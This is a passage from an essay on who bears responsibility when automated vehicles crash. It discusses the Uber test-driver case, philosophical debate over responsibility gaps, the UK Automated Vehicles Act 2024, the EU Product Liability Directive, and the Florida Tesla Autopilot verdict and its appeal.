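McDermid and Porter, who wrote before she was charged, thought either outcome would be troubling. If she was blameless, there might be nobody to hold liable, and if she was liable, it might be for failing to do something that people cannot do. Experts had told them that people can concentrate on monitoring for 30 minutes at most, and perhaps for only ten. The operator had been driving for 19 minutes. They also report that in tests by Volvo, probably the track tests by Victor and colleagues described earlier, some drivers never braked because they did not want to interfere with the car.

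This defence of the operator is limited, because she was streaming a television programme on her phone. But people can be too quick to blame her even when they don't know that. *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* (BBC Science Focus, 2022) is a column by a teacher who presents the case to students as a hypothetical, leaving out the phone and including hints about the limits of human attention. About half of the students still blame the driver rather than the company. This classroom result is informal, but it is what Elish would expect.

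An operator can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if people stop looking for other faults once they have found hers. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of people who supervise drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless organisations make each role's accountability explicit. Explicit accountability will protect operators only if they can perform the roles they are given. If Uber had written "the operator watches for pedestrians at all times" in a job description, it would only have made its operator easier to blame.

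### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that people who see one have too narrow an idea of what holding someone responsible involves. Besides blaming and punishing, people ask each other for reasons, demand repairs and expect changes in behaviour. Tigard thinks people can adapt these practices to machines, as they do to other new circumstances. In the quiet alert case, the company can explain why it let the volume change, compensate the driver and correct the software, even if no one deserves to be punished.

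Peter Königs (2022) challenged believers in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they matter. People already accept that some harms are nobody's fault, such as when a healthy tree falls on a car in a storm. If the company took every reasonable precaution against late drivers, a sceptic could regard a crash that still happened as bad luck of this kind. If it did not, the company is to blame and there is no gap.

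People who believe in responsibility gaps can reply that a company chose to release the car and profits from it, whereas no one chose to release the storm. The victims may therefore reasonably expect more from the company than from the owner of a healthy tree that falls in a storm.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a person must have controlled to be responsible. Matthias requires control over the machine's particular behaviour. Sceptics can say that knowingly creating or accepting the risk is enough. If responsibility requires control over each event, nobody at the manufacturer is responsible for the 200 crashes, because nobody there could have foreseen which drivers would be late. The managers who knew the figure and sold the car are responsible if accepting a known risk is enough.

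The sceptics' premise is more convincing here. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road without looking cannot know which car he will hit, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. But on their premise, nobody is to blame in the headphones case, because nobody knew about that risk or should have known. A sceptic has to accept that result, and it seems right, though the company should still explain what happened and fix the alert.

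John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argued in 2022 that some are worth having. Some decisions are tragic because every option involves doing something seriously wrong. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator faces such a choice, and may feel guilty for years. Danaher thinks it can be better to let a machine decide and accept that nobody is fully responsible.

If nobody took the wheel, the motorway car could face a tragic choice between braking hard in front of a lorry and driving towards road workers. Danaher's argument might apply to that choice, although somebody would still have to write the rule the car follows. The argument does not excuse the ten-second assumption, because the manufacturer could have tested it and could have made the car start slowing earlier, so that the dilemma seldom arose.

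### Immunity for the user in Britain

Legislators can assign duties without settling the philosophical dispute. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong by requiring every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard for safe and legal self-driving. The government can require this entity to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. The Act also makes it a crime for the entity to give the government false or misleading safety information. A company that submitted a proof while knowing that its assumption about drivers was false might be committing an offence.

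The Act calls the person in the driving seat the *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. She is not guilty of any offence that arises from the way the car drives. This immunity normally ends if the car has properly asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out. On its own, this rule would turn the ten-second assumption into a legal duty, and all 20,000 late drivers would lose their immunity.

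Other provisions prevent most of that. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the user has long enough to prepare and take control. The vehicle must also deal safely with a user who fails to do so, which in effect means that a manufacturer's operator model has to include drivers who never respond. If an offence results from the vehicle's breach of this last requirement, the user keeps her immunity. A car that drove into the roadworks would be unlikely to get authorisation.

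The UK Parliament also decided who has to prove what. A driver who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to respond had not run out. If her time had run out but she says the car then failed to deal safely with the situation, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

A verification result is only evidence under this scheme. A manufacturer could use one to support its application, but the Act requires a car to drive to an "acceptably safe standard", and a proof about a model cannot establish that alone. At a driver's trial, the prosecution could present a proof that the car always stops safely, but would have to show that the proof's assumptions about the brakes and the road were true that day. If the car has broken a traffic law, the government may suspend its authorisation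 regardless of the proof, because the infraction is a sufficient ground.

The immunity was not in force when the Act passed, and the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation falls under an earlier law, from 2018, which makes the insurer pay victims first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

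### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by products, explicitly including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A manufacturer could hardly argue that late responses by drivers are unforeseeable when 2 per cent of its customers respond late.

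A proof would again be evidence, here that the car was not defective, but it would not be a defence. The Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A proof could make the defence harder to use, because a company whose engineers have written down the assumption that "the driver responds within ten seconds" cannot easily claim that nobody could have known to check it.

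Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the proof and its assumptions. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation and may then try to recover part of it from the driver.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

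In Florida, by contrast, a jury divided the responsibility between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee crashed a Tesla Model S near Key Largo while using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires an attentive driver. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction into the Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

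The arguments were about industry standards rather than a formal proof, but Tesla's argument had the same conditional form. Its manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". McGee was on a two-lane county road and looking at the floor, so neither condition held. Tesla argued that its design followed the state of the art and guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, under which the driver alone decides when to use such features. It said the plaintiffs were calling Autopilot defective for not stopping drivers from being irresponsible.

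The plaintiffs answered that Tesla could have enforced both conditions. Cadillac already sold a system that would not work on unsuitable roads. McGee's Tesla had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned it. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot, but he could turn it back on by stopping and shifting into Park and then back into Drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge sent two theories of defect to trial, one that drivers could use Autopilot on the wrong roads and the other that it did too little to keep them attentive.

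McGee had admitted that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash, and both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better able than Tesla to avoid it. Judge Beth Bloom still refused to treat him as the only cause. Florida's tests for a defect cover reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and an injury can have more than one legal cause.

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's commentary *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* lists compensatory damages totalling $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted both theories of defect.

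The plaintiffs' case at trial rested on strict liability, under which jurors decide whether a product was defective and caused harm, and do not need to find that its maker was careless. The 33 per cent is therefore not a measure of Tesla's moral blame. The punitive damages do concern fault, because the jury could award them only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

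Tesla has challenged the whole verdict. Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla in the case, argues that courts should not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards and tried to reduce the risks. It cites a Florida appeals court's 2025 decision rejecting punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case. The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To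 Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The Foundation is right that meeting a standard is some evidence of concern for safety. It is weaker evidence if the standard assumes that drivers are attentive and the company's own records show that a driver was repeatedly inattentive. A proof that relied on the same assumption would be weaker evidence for the same reason.

In a case like this one, a proof would normally be evidence. Despite its title, Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (2025) only requires the jury to consider what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product. Florida Statutes' *Government rules defense* (2025) goes further and creates a rebuttable presumption that a product was not defective if it complied with government standards relevant to the harm. The text published by the Florida House of Representatives adds that compliance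 must be compulsory, so a voluntary proof would probably not qualify. But if a regulator required the proof, the manufacturer might gain the presumption, and the victims would have to show that the car was defective anyway, for instance because drivers did not behave as the proof assumed. A regulator that makes proofs compulsory should therefore also require evidence for their assumptions.

### Paying for the harm and answering for it

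If the new headphones block the alert and a court finds the car defective, strict liability lets an injured road worker receive compensation without proving that an engineer was careless. This helps the worker a great deal, but a lack of compensation is not one of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

Strict liability promotes active responsibility most, because it gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent harm. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) describes accountability partly as a way of giving developers such incentives. Suppose the 200 crashes cost £50,000 each, or £10 million in total, and a function that would prevent them costs £4 million. A manufacturer liable for all the damage saves money by adding the function. If courts assign it only 33 per cent, it expects to pay £3.3 million and saves money by leaving the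 function out. Dividing liability gives drivers a reason to be careful, but it cannot make a driver respond faster if she is already responding as fast as she can.

Paying compensation does not explain a crash, and may let a company avoid explaining it. In the legal half of McDermid and Porter's article, Phillip Morgan points out that Uber, as the operator's employer, was probably liable for her negligence, which would give the victim's family a quicker route to compensation. Media reports said that Uber settled with the family, and the terms are not public. Federal investigators examined the software in that case and published their findings, but after a less famous crash, a confidential settlement might end the matter. The 23 strikeouts became widely known largely because Tesla did not settle.

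The British Act creates inspectors who investigate accidents involving automated vehicles to learn from them, not to assign blame. Other countries could do the same. They could also require any manufacturer that pays for a crash to publish which assumption failed, how often it fails in ordinary use, and who will correct it.
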